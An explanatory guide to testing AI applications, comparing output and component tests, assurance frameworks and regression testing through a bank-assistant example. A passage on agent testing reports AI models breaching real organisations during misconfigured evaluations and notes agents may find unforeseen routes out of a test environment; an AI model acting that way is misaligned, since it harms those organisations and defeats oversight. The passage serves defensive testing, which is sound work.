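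Rerunning the old unit tests is not enough, because they check whether a part follows its specification, and the specification may be wrong. Suppose the specification requires the splitting program to keep every passage under 200 words. The program does this, but it puts a rule about early withdrawal in one passage and the exception to it in the next. It passes its unit test, and the assistant still misinforms customers to whom the exception applies.

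### Stand-ins for the model

Much of the code in an application handles the model's answers, which can vary from run to run. To test this code repeatably, engineers replace the model with a mock, or test double, which is a small program that returns prepared answers. A mock avoids paid calls to the model, and it can produce on demand an error that the real model makes once a month.

Three published guides differ on when to test components. GitLab's *Testing AI features* describes how the company tests the AI features of its platform for software developers. Microsoft's guide is for customers who build AI applications on Azure, the company's cloud service. *Component Design* comes from the AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions.

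| | GitLab | Microsoft | AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets deterministic tests | Code that builds requests to the model and handles its responses | Prompt templates, tool selection logic, data formatting and decision trees | As far as possible, every part that neither contains a model nor directly handles its responses |
| When a stand-in replaces the model | In unit, integration and user-interface tests, and in some end-to-end tests of agents | In stress tests, as an option to save money | In unit tests of other parts and some integration tests, but never in acceptance tests |
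| When the complete application runs with the real model | Sparingly, though a minimal set of tests runs continuously | Whenever developers change the system, and also in production | At the final check of a feature |

GitLab limits its end-to-end tests because they are slow and the model's supplier may be unavailable, whereas Microsoft calls testing the entire system after a change non-negotiable. But the two companies mean different things by such a test. GitLab advises its developers to check elements they control, such as the chatbot's name, not the text the model generates, so a chatbot that quoted the wrong penalty would pass GitLab's tests.

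GitLab's test of its code-reviewing agent runs the whole chain of programs with a mock model, then checks that the agent posted a review. This is a good test of the connections between the programs, but it is not an output test in IMDA's sense because it doesn't check the content of any answer.

Microsoft gives more attention to the documents and recommends testing them early and throughout the application's life, including for stale data and mismatched versions. A check for stale data could have found last year's deposit terms in the bank's knowledge base before any customer asked about them.

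### What a stand-in leaves out

A stand-in for the model returns only answers that somebody thought to prepare. Suppose the bank's engineers test a program that reads the penalty from the model's answer, and their stand-in always returns "150". Every unit test passes, but the assistant fails with real customers when the model writes something like "about $150, depending on the date", which the program can't read.

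The AI Alliance expects some integration tests with the real model to reveal answers that nobody foresaw, and tells developers to add those answers to their stand-ins for the model. It also recommends making some stand-ins return unacceptable answers, to test how the rest of the application handles them.

A simple stand-in also gives the same prepared answer when engineers reword the system prompt or a tool's description, though either change could alter a real model's behavior. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* therefore calls for tool stand-ins that also simulate how a tool's description affects the agent's reasoning. Simulating this effect would be difficult without running a model.

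Mocks that stand in for real components can have faults of their own. GitLab warns that a stray "<" or "&" in the material its agent reviews can make the mock silently return placeholder text instead of the prepared answers. A test that checks only whether the agent finished might then pass without running the steps the engineer wanted to test.

Even developers who use stand-ins heavily leave much of their code untested. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined the code around the model in real agents. On average, the developers' tests ran less than half of the lines and less than 40% of the branches, the alternative paths a program can take at each decision. The tests may check even less code than they run, because a test can run a line without checking its result. Testing more of the code can be difficult because a value from the model may pass through several components before it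 reaches the code under test, and the engineer has to build stand-ins that match what each component expects.

### Do component tests predict system failures?

Researchers have studied this question closely for self-driving cars. The models in the early studies turn camera images into steering commands, so the results apply to language applications only by analogy.

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, tested two steering models in 50 simulated road scenarios. In the offline test, each model received a fixed series of images and failed if its steering angles differed from the correct ones by an average of 2.5 degrees or more. In the online test, each model steered a simulated car and failed if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane.

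The offline test missed 22 of the 46 scenarios that the first model failed online, and 17 of the 41 that the second failed. In one scenario the steering error was always below 1 degree, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres off centre. Small errors can add up online because each wrong angle moves the car slightly and so changes the next image, which doesn't happen offline.

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with three models and 90 scenarios in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* The totals for all three models show that a good offline result was weak evidence of a good online result.

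| Offline result | Failed online | Passed online | Share that failed online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 74 | 2 | 97% |
| Passed | 150 | 44 | 77% |
| All | 224 | 46 | 83% |

A failure offline was almost always a real problem. But a model that passed offline still failed online 77% of the time, only slightly less often than the average of 83%. The researchers looked for conditions under which the two tests agree, so that developers could skip some simulations, which could take as long as 20 to 30 minutes each. They found none that predicted agreement with a probability above 71%.

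Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, objected that the 2019 study averaged the steering error over the whole drive, so long stretches of good driving could hide large errors just before the car left its lane. They also objected that the study took the correct steering angles from an autopilot that followed a different path and therefore saw different images.

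Stocco and colleagues used a small radio-controlled car on an 11-metre track, and a simulation of both. They corrupted the camera images, for instance with artificial fog, and examined only the three seconds before the car left the track. They took the correct steering angle for each image from the most similar image in the training data. The model test and the system test now agreed in 94% and 100% of cases for the two models in simulation, and in 83% and 86% with the physical car. When they averaged over whole drives in the simulation, as the earlier study had, the model test again missed many failures.

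The two teams' results are compatible. Stocco and colleagues could pick the right three seconds only because they knew when the car had failed. Their result supports tracing a known failure to the model, but it does not show that a developer could have predicted the failure before the first drive, when nobody knows which seconds matter.

Newer research suggests that a component test better predicts the whole system's performance when it measures what the system has to achieve. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published offline scores with results from simulated driving. The distance between a model's planned path and a recorded one did not correlate significantly with driving performance. A newer offline score, which accounts for collisions, leaving the road and progress along the route, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with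 driving performance.

That figure comes from only eight driving methods, and their order still changed between offline tests and simulated driving. SafeDrive ranked third offline but fifth in simulation, where it lost points for driving too slowly. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore treats offline scores as proxy evidence, not a substitute for interactive driving. One reason is that recorded traffic does not react to the car.

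Many component errors do not make the whole system fail. *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng et al., 2025) measured how often an error in one module caused a driving system to fail. The system failed in 1% of cases on average when the module that predicts other vehicles' movements was wrong by 10 centimetres, and in 45% when it was wrong by a metre. Developers who set a pass mark for a component need to know which errors the rest of the system can tolerate.

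The same study gives a reason not to rely only on tests of the whole system. One existing search method found 98 system failures, of which only two came from the control module alone. Another found 265, of which only three did. The researchers argue that such searches can favour failures of the weakest modules. Their own search, which targeted the control module, found about twice as many of its failures as the best existing method did.

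Gains from separately tested retrieval improvements also may not add up when the improvements are combined. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), the three best improvements to a retrieval system, each measured separately, should together have raised retrieval quality by 47%. The combined system improved by only 17%, perhaps because the improvements fixed some of the same searches. The study used one constructed test bed with at most 93 retrieval queries per experiment, so the gap may differ elsewhere. It also found that the design choices that most affected retrieval quality were not the ones that most affected how well the documents supported the answers.

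Samuel and colleagues were more optimistic about retrieval scores, but they scored complete retrieval setups instead of adding up separate gains. The bank could reasonably use component tests to choose three promising improvements, as long as it then measures all three together.

Tests of the whole can also improve component tests. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded the messages between the modules of a driving system during complete simulated drives, then used them to rebuild the planning module's inputs and test that module alone. The module tests detected the same 658 collisions and reduced the time to reproduce failures by 44% to 78%. The bank could similarly reuse the traces of its wrong answers to test the model without running the retriever.

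### Before an agent's first complete run

Suppose the bank wants to test its deposit-closing agent in 500 simulated conversations. If somebody left a working password for the real account system in the test environment, one mistake could close a real customer's deposit. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

The bank should therefore check the environment before it runs the agent there. An ordinary program in that environment can try to reach the real account system and the open internet, and both attempts should fail. The tester can then call each tool directly as a user who lacks permission. Microsoft similarly recommends rigorous tests to ensure that each user or role can access only the documents it is allowed to.

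A stand-in for the model is especially useful here because the tester can make it misbehave. Suppose the real agent requests a forbidden transfer in one conversation out of 2,000. A test of 500 conversations has only a 22% chance of including such a request (1 − 0.9995⁵⁰⁰), so the bank could finish the test without learning whether the tool would block the transfer. A stand-in can request the transfer on the first attempt, using invented accounts.

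These checks cover only the routes somebody thought of, and a real agent may find another. The bank should run a handful of conversations first, with someone watching who can stop the agent, and read the logs before running the rest.

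## How do other assurance approaches divide the work?

Assurance means gathering evidence that a product is safe enough to use. Some approaches divide an AI application into parts, as IMDA's component tests do. Others divide the work by stage of development, the setting in which people use the application, the organisation responsible, or the harm to be prevented. Many call their divisions "layers" or "levels", so the same word can mean different things in different approaches. All of them are compatible with testing outputs before components, but several are meant to find failures that would never appear in an answer.

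### Parts of the product

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) divides an application into three layers. The guardrail layer contains the filters and rules that limit what the application may accept and produce. The orchestration layer finds documents, builds the prompt and processes the model's answer. The system layer is everything around them, including the screen, the logs and the monitoring. In the bank's assistant, the two filters belong to the guardrail layer, the retriever and system prompt to the orchestration layer, and the chat window to the system layer.

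The framework starts from six kinds of risk and assigns each to the layers most directly responsible. To find factual errors, the tester looks mainly at orchestration, using a "golden set" of questions with expert-approved answers. To find harmful advice, the tester looks mainly at the guardrails and sends requests that the application should refuse. To test privacy, the tester plants invented names and record numbers in the documents, tries to make the application reveal them, and can then use a simple program to search the responses for them.

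IMDA's component tests often start from a failure that has already happened, whereas this framework starts from a possible failure and identifies in advance the layer likely to be at fault. This saves time when the guess is right. But if the bank's assistant quotes the wrong penalty because the input filter deleted the words "three months", a tester following the framework would check orchestration first, although the fault is in the guardrails. Zhou does tell testers to watch for interactions between layers.

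The framework draws on work with an assistant that answers questions about clinical research software. The assistant could fail, for example, by mixing old and current procedures, commenting on clinical matters when it should only explain the software, or giving large academic centres fuller guidance than small community sites. Zhou promises a case study of this assistant but gives only examples of failures, with no counts or test scores, and acknowledges that nobody has yet evaluated the framework across several organisations. The framework is a sensible checklist, but there is no evidence that it finds more faults than another way of dividing the work.

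Adding a system layer is useful because the system can fail even when every answer is right. Suppose the bank's assistant never shows an account number to the wrong person but keeps every number in a log that hundreds of employees can read. An output test would miss this. A test of the logs would check whether they leave out sensitive details but still record enough to investigate an incident.

Ma and colleagues also use three layers, but they divide the application by how predictable each part is. Their shell contains ordinary software such as interfaces and tools, their orchestration layer builds the prompts, and their inference core is the model itself, which has no layer of its own in the other framework. The layer therefore determines the testing method. Ordinary unit tests suit the shell, but the inference core needs statistical tests. For example, a tester could describe the same programming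 task in 100 ways and require working code for at least 95 of them.

Coverage of "all three layers" could therefore mean different things in two test reports, so a buyer who reads such a claim should ask for a list of the parts covered.

### Failures that leave the answers unchanged

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, divides its AI Testing Guide into four layers. Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* dates version 1.0, which contains 32 tests, to November 2025.

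| Layer | Number of tests | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 14 | Prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data, hallucinations, users' over-reliance on AI |
| Model | 7 | Poisoned training data, attacks that reveal whether a person's record was in the training data |
| Infrastructure | 6 | Tampering with software from suppliers, plugins that exceed their limits |
| Data | 5 | Harmful content in the data, collecting more personal data than necessary |

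The guide puts threat modelling before testing, so the tester first works out what an attacker might want and how they could get it, then picks tests to match. Practical DevSecOps' *OWASP AI Testing Guide Explained* describes the four layers as closely aligned with Google's Secure AI Framework.

Many of the application tests could be output tests, but the infrastructure tests are meant to find problems that may not affect the outputs. Suppose a criminal tampers with a software library that the bank's assistant uses, and the library starts copying every customer's message to an outside server. The assistant's answers stay the same, so an output test of any size would miss the tampering. The bank could find it by checking where its software came from and monitoring which servers the assistant contacts.

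The bank cannot run some of the model tests itself. For example, it cannot search a rented model's training data for poisoned examples, so it has to rely on evidence from the supplier.

*AI security testing*, from the OWASP AI Exchange, a separate OWASP project, asks testers of agents to decide in advance which layers they will test and how thoroughly. It also asks them to report as findings the kinds of threat they did not test. This is good advice for any test, because readers can't tell from a bare "pass" what the tester left out.

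The project also recommends combining AI red teaming with ordinary security testing. A server that connects an agent to its tools may be open to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone inserts database commands into an input. A red teamer who only chats with the agent could easily miss this vulnerability.

### Stages of development

ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an international technical specification, applies the general ISO standards for software testing to AI systems. In those standards, a "test level" is one of the stages from unit testing to acceptance testing, not a part of the product such as the retriever.

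Zhou's framework divides the product into layers but orders the tests by stage of development. Unit tests of the filters, retriever and prompt-building code run whenever the code changes. Larger sets of questions about facts, privacy and bias then run on a trial version, and bad results can stop that version from moving to the next stage. Tests of realistic scenarios come before release, and monitoring after.

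Before release, the bank could run a shadow deployment, in which staff keep answering customers while the assistant answers the same questions. The bank would store the assistant's answers without sending them and compare them with the staff's. This would give the bank real questions before release, which many organisations in the Singapore pilot had trouble finding. It would not show how customers react to the assistant, because they would never see its answers.

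### Three settings at NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, studies such reactions in a research programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024), in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, describe three levels of testing:

- In model testing, a program sends the application a fixed script of prompts.
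- In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules.
- In field testing, people use the application for an ordinary task.

All three of ARIA's levels test the complete application, even the one called model testing. The testers have no access to its components, so in IMDA's terms all three levels are output tests, and ARIA leaves out component testing.

The programme uses harmless tasks to stand in for dangerous ones. In the pilot, an assistant that discusses TV series without spoilers stood in for one that must protect private or dangerous information. A meal planner represented the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias. A travel planner tested whether an application confidently states false information. The instructions to red teamers gave the example of driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.

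An application can break its rules by releasing forbidden information or by withholding permitted information. The TV assistant would fail if it avoided spoilers by refusing to discuss the series.

Trained annotators judge the conversations from all three levels by the same criteria, without being told which level each conversation came from. The red teamers and field testers also fill in questionnaires. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how the programme combines all this in a "measurement tree", in which each branch summarises the results below it. In the pilot, the score at the top of the tree was the worst of the three levels' scores, so a good result at one level could not offset a bad result at another.

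### What the pilot found

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher scores mean more risk.

| Application | Scripted prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
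| A, travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV assistant | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The scores show that the setting matters. The travel planner and the TV assistant looked less risky in the scripted test than when people used them, while the meal planner looked much riskier. A developer who had only the scripted result would not know whether to adjust it up or down. The scores do not show which application is safest, because each had a different task.

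Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible explanations for the meal planner's results. Its users may have missed problems that the annotators noticed, the application may handle isolated automated prompts badly, or the script may not resemble the way people plan meals. The pilot's results don't establish which of these is correct. The meal script had only eight prompts, all variations on hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and the researchers warn that the high scores came from small samples. Because the overall score is the worst of the three scores, this small sample also determined the final result.

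Part of the difference between settings comes from the scoring. Annotators answered five questions about conversations at every level, but the red teaming and field testing scores also included the testers' own ratings and answers to other questions, for instance about superfluous information. Averaging only the five shared questions gives a fairer comparison.

| Application | Scripted prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
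|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planner | 0.72 | 3.04 | 2.13 |
| B, TV assistant | 2.29 | 3.74 | 2.88 |
| C, meal planner | 6.30 | 3.41 | 2.84 |

The script still gives the lowest score for two applications and the highest for the third, but field testing is no longer the riskiest setting for the TV assistant. Field testing's original score of 4.29 depended heavily on the users' ratings, which the programme summarised by their median of 5.00. Using their mean of 3.33 would have put field testing slightly below red teaming.

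The TV assistant also shows why users cannot replace expert graders. When field testers rated whether it had revealed spoilers, the risk score was 0, while the annotators' score for broken rules in field testing was 3.26. Some of the gap arose because the annotators also counted permitted information that the assistant withheld. But a viewer who hasn't seen a series may not recognise a spoiler, just as a bank customer may not recognise a wrong penalty.

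The annotators had difficulty too, answering "unable to determine" in 111 of their 964 first-round judgements about whether an application had broken a rule.

All these numbers are uncertain. They come from 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated conversations, and the scores include no margin of error. Greenberg and colleagues therefore advise against using the scores to rank models. The pilot shows that one organisation can run and combine all three kinds of test, but it is far too small to show how much riskier real use is than a scripted test.

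### What people do with an answer

Field testing can show what happens after the application answers. Schwartz and colleagues argue that after learning what an application produces, an evaluator still needs to know whether people see the output, how they understand it, whether they act on it, and what happens when they do.

Suppose the bank tries two versions of its assistant, and each tells 50 of every 1,000 customers the wrong penalty. The first version puts a link to the official terms beside each penalty, and half of the misinformed customers click it and discover the mistake. The second version hides the link in a menu, and only a tenth discover the mistake. Both versions would get the same score on an output test, but 25 customers in every 1,000 would rely on a wrong figure with the first version, compared with 45 with the second.

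*Reality Check* (2025) places field tests in a controlled and protected environment, so an organisation can run them before public release. It also says that a model is less likely to have seen a field test's questions in training, because developers can't easily predict what thousands of people will type. A field test with 19 people offers much less protection against this.

ARIA's field tests still differed from real use. Testers worked on assigned tasks, and the questionnaire asked how likely they were to take the recommended trip, not whether they took it. The programme also shows every application on the same screen, without the application's name. This makes comparisons fairer, but it would remove the difference between the bank's two versions. The bank would need a field test with its own screen and customers.

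NIST has since turned to helping organisations design their own evaluations. Its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's goals. In September, NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations. NIST's evaluation programmes do not set pass marks, so a company would still have to decide what result is good enough.

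### Who has to do the testing

The approaches so far give little guidance on which company should do the work. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes three kinds of audit. A governance audit examines the company that develops a model, including its procedures and records. A model audit examines the model before its release. An application audit examines a product built on the model.

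Each audit informs the others. If model auditors find that a model is unreliable in Malay, the auditor of the bank's assistant knows to include questions in Malay. If the assistant then gives customers harmful answers and the bank complains to the model developer, the developer's next governance audit can examine how it handled the complaint.

An application audit covers the filters, retriever, prompts and screen together. Zhou's three layers therefore fall mostly within this one layer. The audits show whom to ask for evidence, but they are too broad to show which part of the assistant caused a wrong answer.

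The EU's AI Act divides the work similarly. The supplier of a general-purpose model generally has to document how it trained and tested the model, and explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it. If the model poses what the Act calls a systemic risk, the supplier must also evaluate it, including with adversarial tests.

A company that releases an AI system under its own name is responsible for that system. If the system counts as high-risk, the company must test it before release against measures and thresholds it defined in advance. Organisations that only use a high-risk system have lighter duties, such as following the instructions and arranging for people to oversee it.

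Suppose the bank opens a branch in Frankfurt. An assistant that assesses whether individuals are creditworthy would normally be high-risk, and the bank would be responsible for testing it even though another company made the model. The assistant that answers questions about deposits would probably not be high-risk, but the bank would have to tell customers that they are talking to an AI system.

The duties for suppliers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. As of October 2026, most duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

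Under the Act, the model's supplier gives the bank evidence mainly as documents. These can save the bank some work, but they cannot replace its own tests, because a model that is safe by itself may be less safe inside the assistant.

### From a hazard to a requirement on a part

Safety engineers at the University of York start with the harm they want to prevent. Engineers using their method for whole autonomous systems, Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE), first describe where the system will operate and which situations could become dangerous, then derive safety requirements for the system and its design. In a companion method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), they make a requirement on a machine-learning component measurable, then gather evidence about the component's data, training, testing and deployment. They assemble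 the evidence into a safety case, an argument that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

In a constructed example, the hazard is that a bank's assistant tells a customer the wrong penalty for closing a deposit, and she then closes it. The bank decides to allow this in at most 1 in 10,000 closures. Before any closure, a separate program calculates the penalty and blocks the closure if the assistant quoted a different figure. The bank believes this check stops 99% of mistaken closures. The assistant may then be wrong in up to 1% of cases, because 1% of 1% is 1 in 10,000.

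The engineers divide this 1% between the retriever and the model. They allow the retriever to miss the current terms in 0.5% of cases, and the model to misstate the penalty in another 0.5% even though it has the right terms. This turns a hazard for the customer into a requirement that the bank can test on the retriever alone.

Testing the three claims separately takes far fewer conversations than testing directly for a failure as rare as a mistaken closure. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that mistaken closures occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, the bank would need 29,956 test conversations without one.

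| Claim | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| The retriever misses the current terms less than 0.5% of the time | 817 |
| The model misstates the penalty less than 0.5% of the time when it has the right terms | 817 |
| The final check misses less than 1% of wrong figures | 408 |
| Total | 2,042 |

These numbers give the bank 95% confidence in all three claims together. Each claim needs slightly more than 95% confidence by itself, because there are three chances to be wrong.

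The saving depends on the argument being right. If the program that checks the penalty reads the same outdated terms as the assistant, it will approve the wrong figure every time. Up to 1% of closures could then be wrong, which is 100 times the limit. The engineers also forgot the input filter, which might delete the words "three months" before the retriever or the model sees them. All 2,042 tests could pass without revealing the problem, whereas an ordinary output test might expose it on the first day.

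The York methods also fit a rented language model less well than a component the bank trains itself, because the bank cannot examine the rented model's training data. Zhou notes that existing assurance work has mainly dealt with classifiers and perception models, not with features that generate text. The bank could still use the methods to decide what its retriever, filters and tools have to achieve.

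### Output-first testing beside the alternatives

| Approach | What it divides | Order | What passes between the divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA's Starter Kit | The whole application and its parts | Outputs, then components | Failures that show where to look |
| Zhou | Guardrails, orchestration and the surrounding system | Small tests during development, then larger ones | Reports that can stop a version from moving on |
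| OWASP | Application, model, infrastructure and data | Threat modelling, then the tests that match | A list of threats |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Stages of testing | Usually from small pieces to the whole | Results from earlier stages |
| ARIA | Scripted, hostile and ordinary use | No level depends on passing another | Scores that meet in a single tree |
| Mökander and colleagues | Developer, model and application | Coordinated audits, not one fixed sequence | Findings, in both directions |
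| EU AI Act | Model suppliers, system providers and users | Main checks before release, then monitoring | Documents about the model's abilities and limits |
| SACE and AMLAS | Hazards in the whole and requirements on parts | Hazard, then requirement, then evidence | Requirements downwards, evidence upwards |

The main strength of testing outputs first is that the bank doesn't need to know in advance how its assistant will fail. Threat models, risk tables and safety cases depend on somebody thinking of the danger, as the forgotten input filter shows. An output test can catch a wrong answer even if nobody can explain it yet.

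Its main weakness is that it detects only failures that appear in the test responses. It would miss the account numbers in the log, the library that copies customers' messages and the link that customers can't find. Component tests, which IMDA recommends as the next step, might find the first two if somebody thought to test the logs and the library. To learn about the link, the bank would have to watch people use the assistant.

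## What must be tested again after a repair or update?

After a repair or update, the bank should run its full output test again and compare the results with the old ones question by question. The full test is needed because other parts may have depended on the repaired part's old behaviour. The bank should then try questions that nobody used while making the change. It also has to test again when its supplier changes the model.

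### How a better part can make the whole worse

Correcting only one of two errors that cancel out can make the answers wrong, as with the bank's penalty program. A repair can also improve one part without helping the rest of the system. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) studied a system that finds cars and pedestrians in pictures from two cameras. One model estimates distances, and separate detectors use its estimates. The researchers replaced the distance model with one that made smaller errors on average, then retrained the detectors to work with it. One car detector's score still fell from 39.9 to 38.8 out of 100.

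The new distance model was more accurate for nearby objects but less accurate for distant ones, and most cars were far away. A drop of about one point could be partly chance, but one pedestrian detector's score fell much further, from 34.4 to 27.6. The score recovered when the researchers trained the detector only on nearby pedestrians, and the new distance model then helped it, so the repair had needed a matching change in the detector.

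The system contained no language model, but the risk is the same wherever one part uses another's output. Nushi and colleagues also found that some corrections to their captioning system made the captions worse.

### IMDA's rules for testing again

IMDA tells developers who adjust a system prompt to run the full test set again, because fixing one kind of failure may cause others. Suppose the bank stops a data leak by adding the instruction "Never discuss another person's account". The assistant then refuses to help a woman with an account she holds jointly with her son, and a test that covered only leaks would miss this refusal.

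IMDA names three occasions for testing again after release. The examples in the table are invented.

| Occasion | IMDA's advice | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Run a smaller, targeted part of the original tests, and expand it if more has changed | 60 questions about deposits every three months |
| User feedback | Update the tests if they left out something that users need | Customers ask about joint accounts, which the test did not cover |
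| Significant change, such as a new feature, model, system prompt or integration | Repeat the same tests | The bank switches to a new model |

IMDA sets no fixed interval for reviews, but recommends more frequent ones where safety depends on recent information, as with clinical guidance.

Repeating the same tests is a good way to find out whether a change broke something that used to work, but it doesn't cover new features. If the bank starts letting its assistant close deposits, it has to write tests for that too. Expected answers can also go out of date. When the bank changes its penalties in January, it has to correct the answer key before rerunning the tests, or an assistant that still quotes last year's terms will pass.

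### Eleven repairs and five new failures

In a hypothetical example, the bank rewrites its assistant's system prompt and asks the old and new versions the same 200 questions. Failures fall from 20 to 14.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 175 | 5 |
| Old version wrong | 11 | 9 |

The assistant gained 11 correct answers and lost five, for a net gain of six. Somebody has to read all five new errors, because a few serious ones can outweigh 11 trivial repairs.

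The bank also needs to know whether the improvement could be luck. Only the 16 questions with a changed result bear on this. If the two versions were equally good, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 5, in either direction, is:

2 × [C(16,11) + C(16,12) + … + C(16,16)] ÷ 2¹⁶ = 2 × 6,885 ÷ 65,536 ≈ 0.21

Here C(16,11) is the number of ways to choose 11 questions out of 16. Statisticians call this calculation an exact McNemar test, and its result a p-value. A split at least this uneven would happen about one time in five even if the new prompt were no better, so the bank has neither established nor ruled out an improvement. If a test of 1,000 questions had the same proportions (55 repairs and 25 new failures), the p-value would be about 0.001.

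The totals alone are not enough for this calculation. If the new prompt had repaired six answers and spoiled none, failures would also have fallen from 20 to 14, but the p-value would have been 0.03.

### Results that change without a repair

Some results change even when nobody has changed the application. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran a small Llama model twice on 25,282 test questions with the same settings. The score changed on 1.3% of the questions, although the overall accuracy stayed almost the same. The likely cause is tiny rounding errors, which can alter an answer even at a temperature of zero. Changing only the hardware or the software that ran the model raised the share to as much as 2.8%.

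A 1.3% rate of change would mean two or three changed results on the bank's 200 questions, and more at a higher temperature. Before attributing all five new failures to the new prompt, the bank should run the old version twice and count the results that change. It can then ask each of the five questions ten times with each version. If the old version answers a question correctly every time and the new version gets it wrong every time, the new prompt has caused that failure, regardless of the p-value for the whole test.

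Whether scores rise or fall matters more than how many change. Kübler and colleagues tested two versions of the model that used less precise arithmetic to need fewer computing resources. Their scores differed from the original's on 8.7% and 9.0% of the questions. The first version was as accurate as the original, but the second was 0.8 percentage points less accurate (p ≈ 0.00002). A rule that allowed drops of up to two points would have missed this loss.

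### Questions the engineers have not seen

Engineers can eliminate every known failure without improving the assistant much. Suppose they paste the right answers to the 20 failed questions into the system prompt. The assistant passes all 20, but a customer who asks about a slightly different deposit still gets a wrong answer. This is called overfitting, because the repair fits the known cases without fixing what caused them.

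Overfitting can also happen by accident. An engineer might try 15 wordings of the system prompt and keep the one with the best score on the 200 questions. Some of its lead is probably luck. A McNemar test on the same questions would make the improvement look more certain than it is, because the test is valid only if the bank chose the new version without using its results on those questions.

The bank should therefore set some questions aside before the repair begins. It could divide 400 questions at random into two sets of 200 and show the engineers only one. Once the engineers have chosen a final version, somebody else runs the old and new versions on the other set. If failures fall from 20 to 4 on the set the engineers saw but only from 21 to 19 on the unseen set, most of the apparent improvement will not reach customers.

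If the engineers read the 19 failures and repair them, those questions are no longer unseen, and the bank needs new ones. Recent customer questions are a good source, but rewording the old failures is not a substitute for new questions.

### An order for testing a repair

Suppose the bank's assistant quoted last year's penalty, so the bank told it to prefer the newest terms. The bank can start with the test that takes the least effort and stop as soon as one fails.

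1. Ask the failed question several times. If the answer is still wrong, the repair has not worked.
2. Test the changed part. Here the tester gives the model and the new system prompt a mixture of old and current terms, without running the retriever, and checks which terms the model uses.
3. Run the full output test and compare it with the previous run question by question. The assistant might now ignore an older document that is still in force.
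4. Run the unseen questions on both versions.

If the third step reveals a serious new failure, the engineers revise the repair and begin again. They should not use the unseen questions until they believe they have finished.

### Three bugs that Anthropic's tests missed

Full test runs can still miss faults, as Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows. In early August 2025, users began to report worse answers from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. At first, the company could not tell these reports apart from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and found three separate bugs in the systems that run its models.

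The first bug sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made the bug far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of those requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

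A wrong setting caused another bug, which put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers and obvious errors into some code. Anthropic reversed the setting change on 2 September.

A repair exposed the remaining bug. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable next word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they corrected what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable words, and after its removal the shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time, and the bug behaved differently depending on whether debugging tools were switched on.

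The engineers wrote a small program that reproduced this bug so they could isolate it. The program gave correct results on ordinary processors, which suggested that the fault was in the software for Google's AI chips. Anthropic then replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation.

Anthropic's evaluations had missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

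### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes another decline in quality during March and April 2026. This time the causes were in the products built around the model, and there was no effect on the API, which developers use to access the model directly.

| Change | What users noticed | Why it got through | End of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
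| 4 March: less reasoning by default | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | Tests showed a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted in return for faster answers | Reversed 7 April |
| 26 March: deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools | It happened only in resumed sessions, and an unrelated change hid it in most of them | Fixed 10 April |
| 16 April: a limit on the length of replies | Worse coding | The evaluations that Anthropic ran showed no loss | Reversed 20 April |

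The changes affected different users at different times, so they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. The 4 March change was a misjudgement, because the tests had detected the loss of quality but Anthropic underestimated how much users valued that quality.

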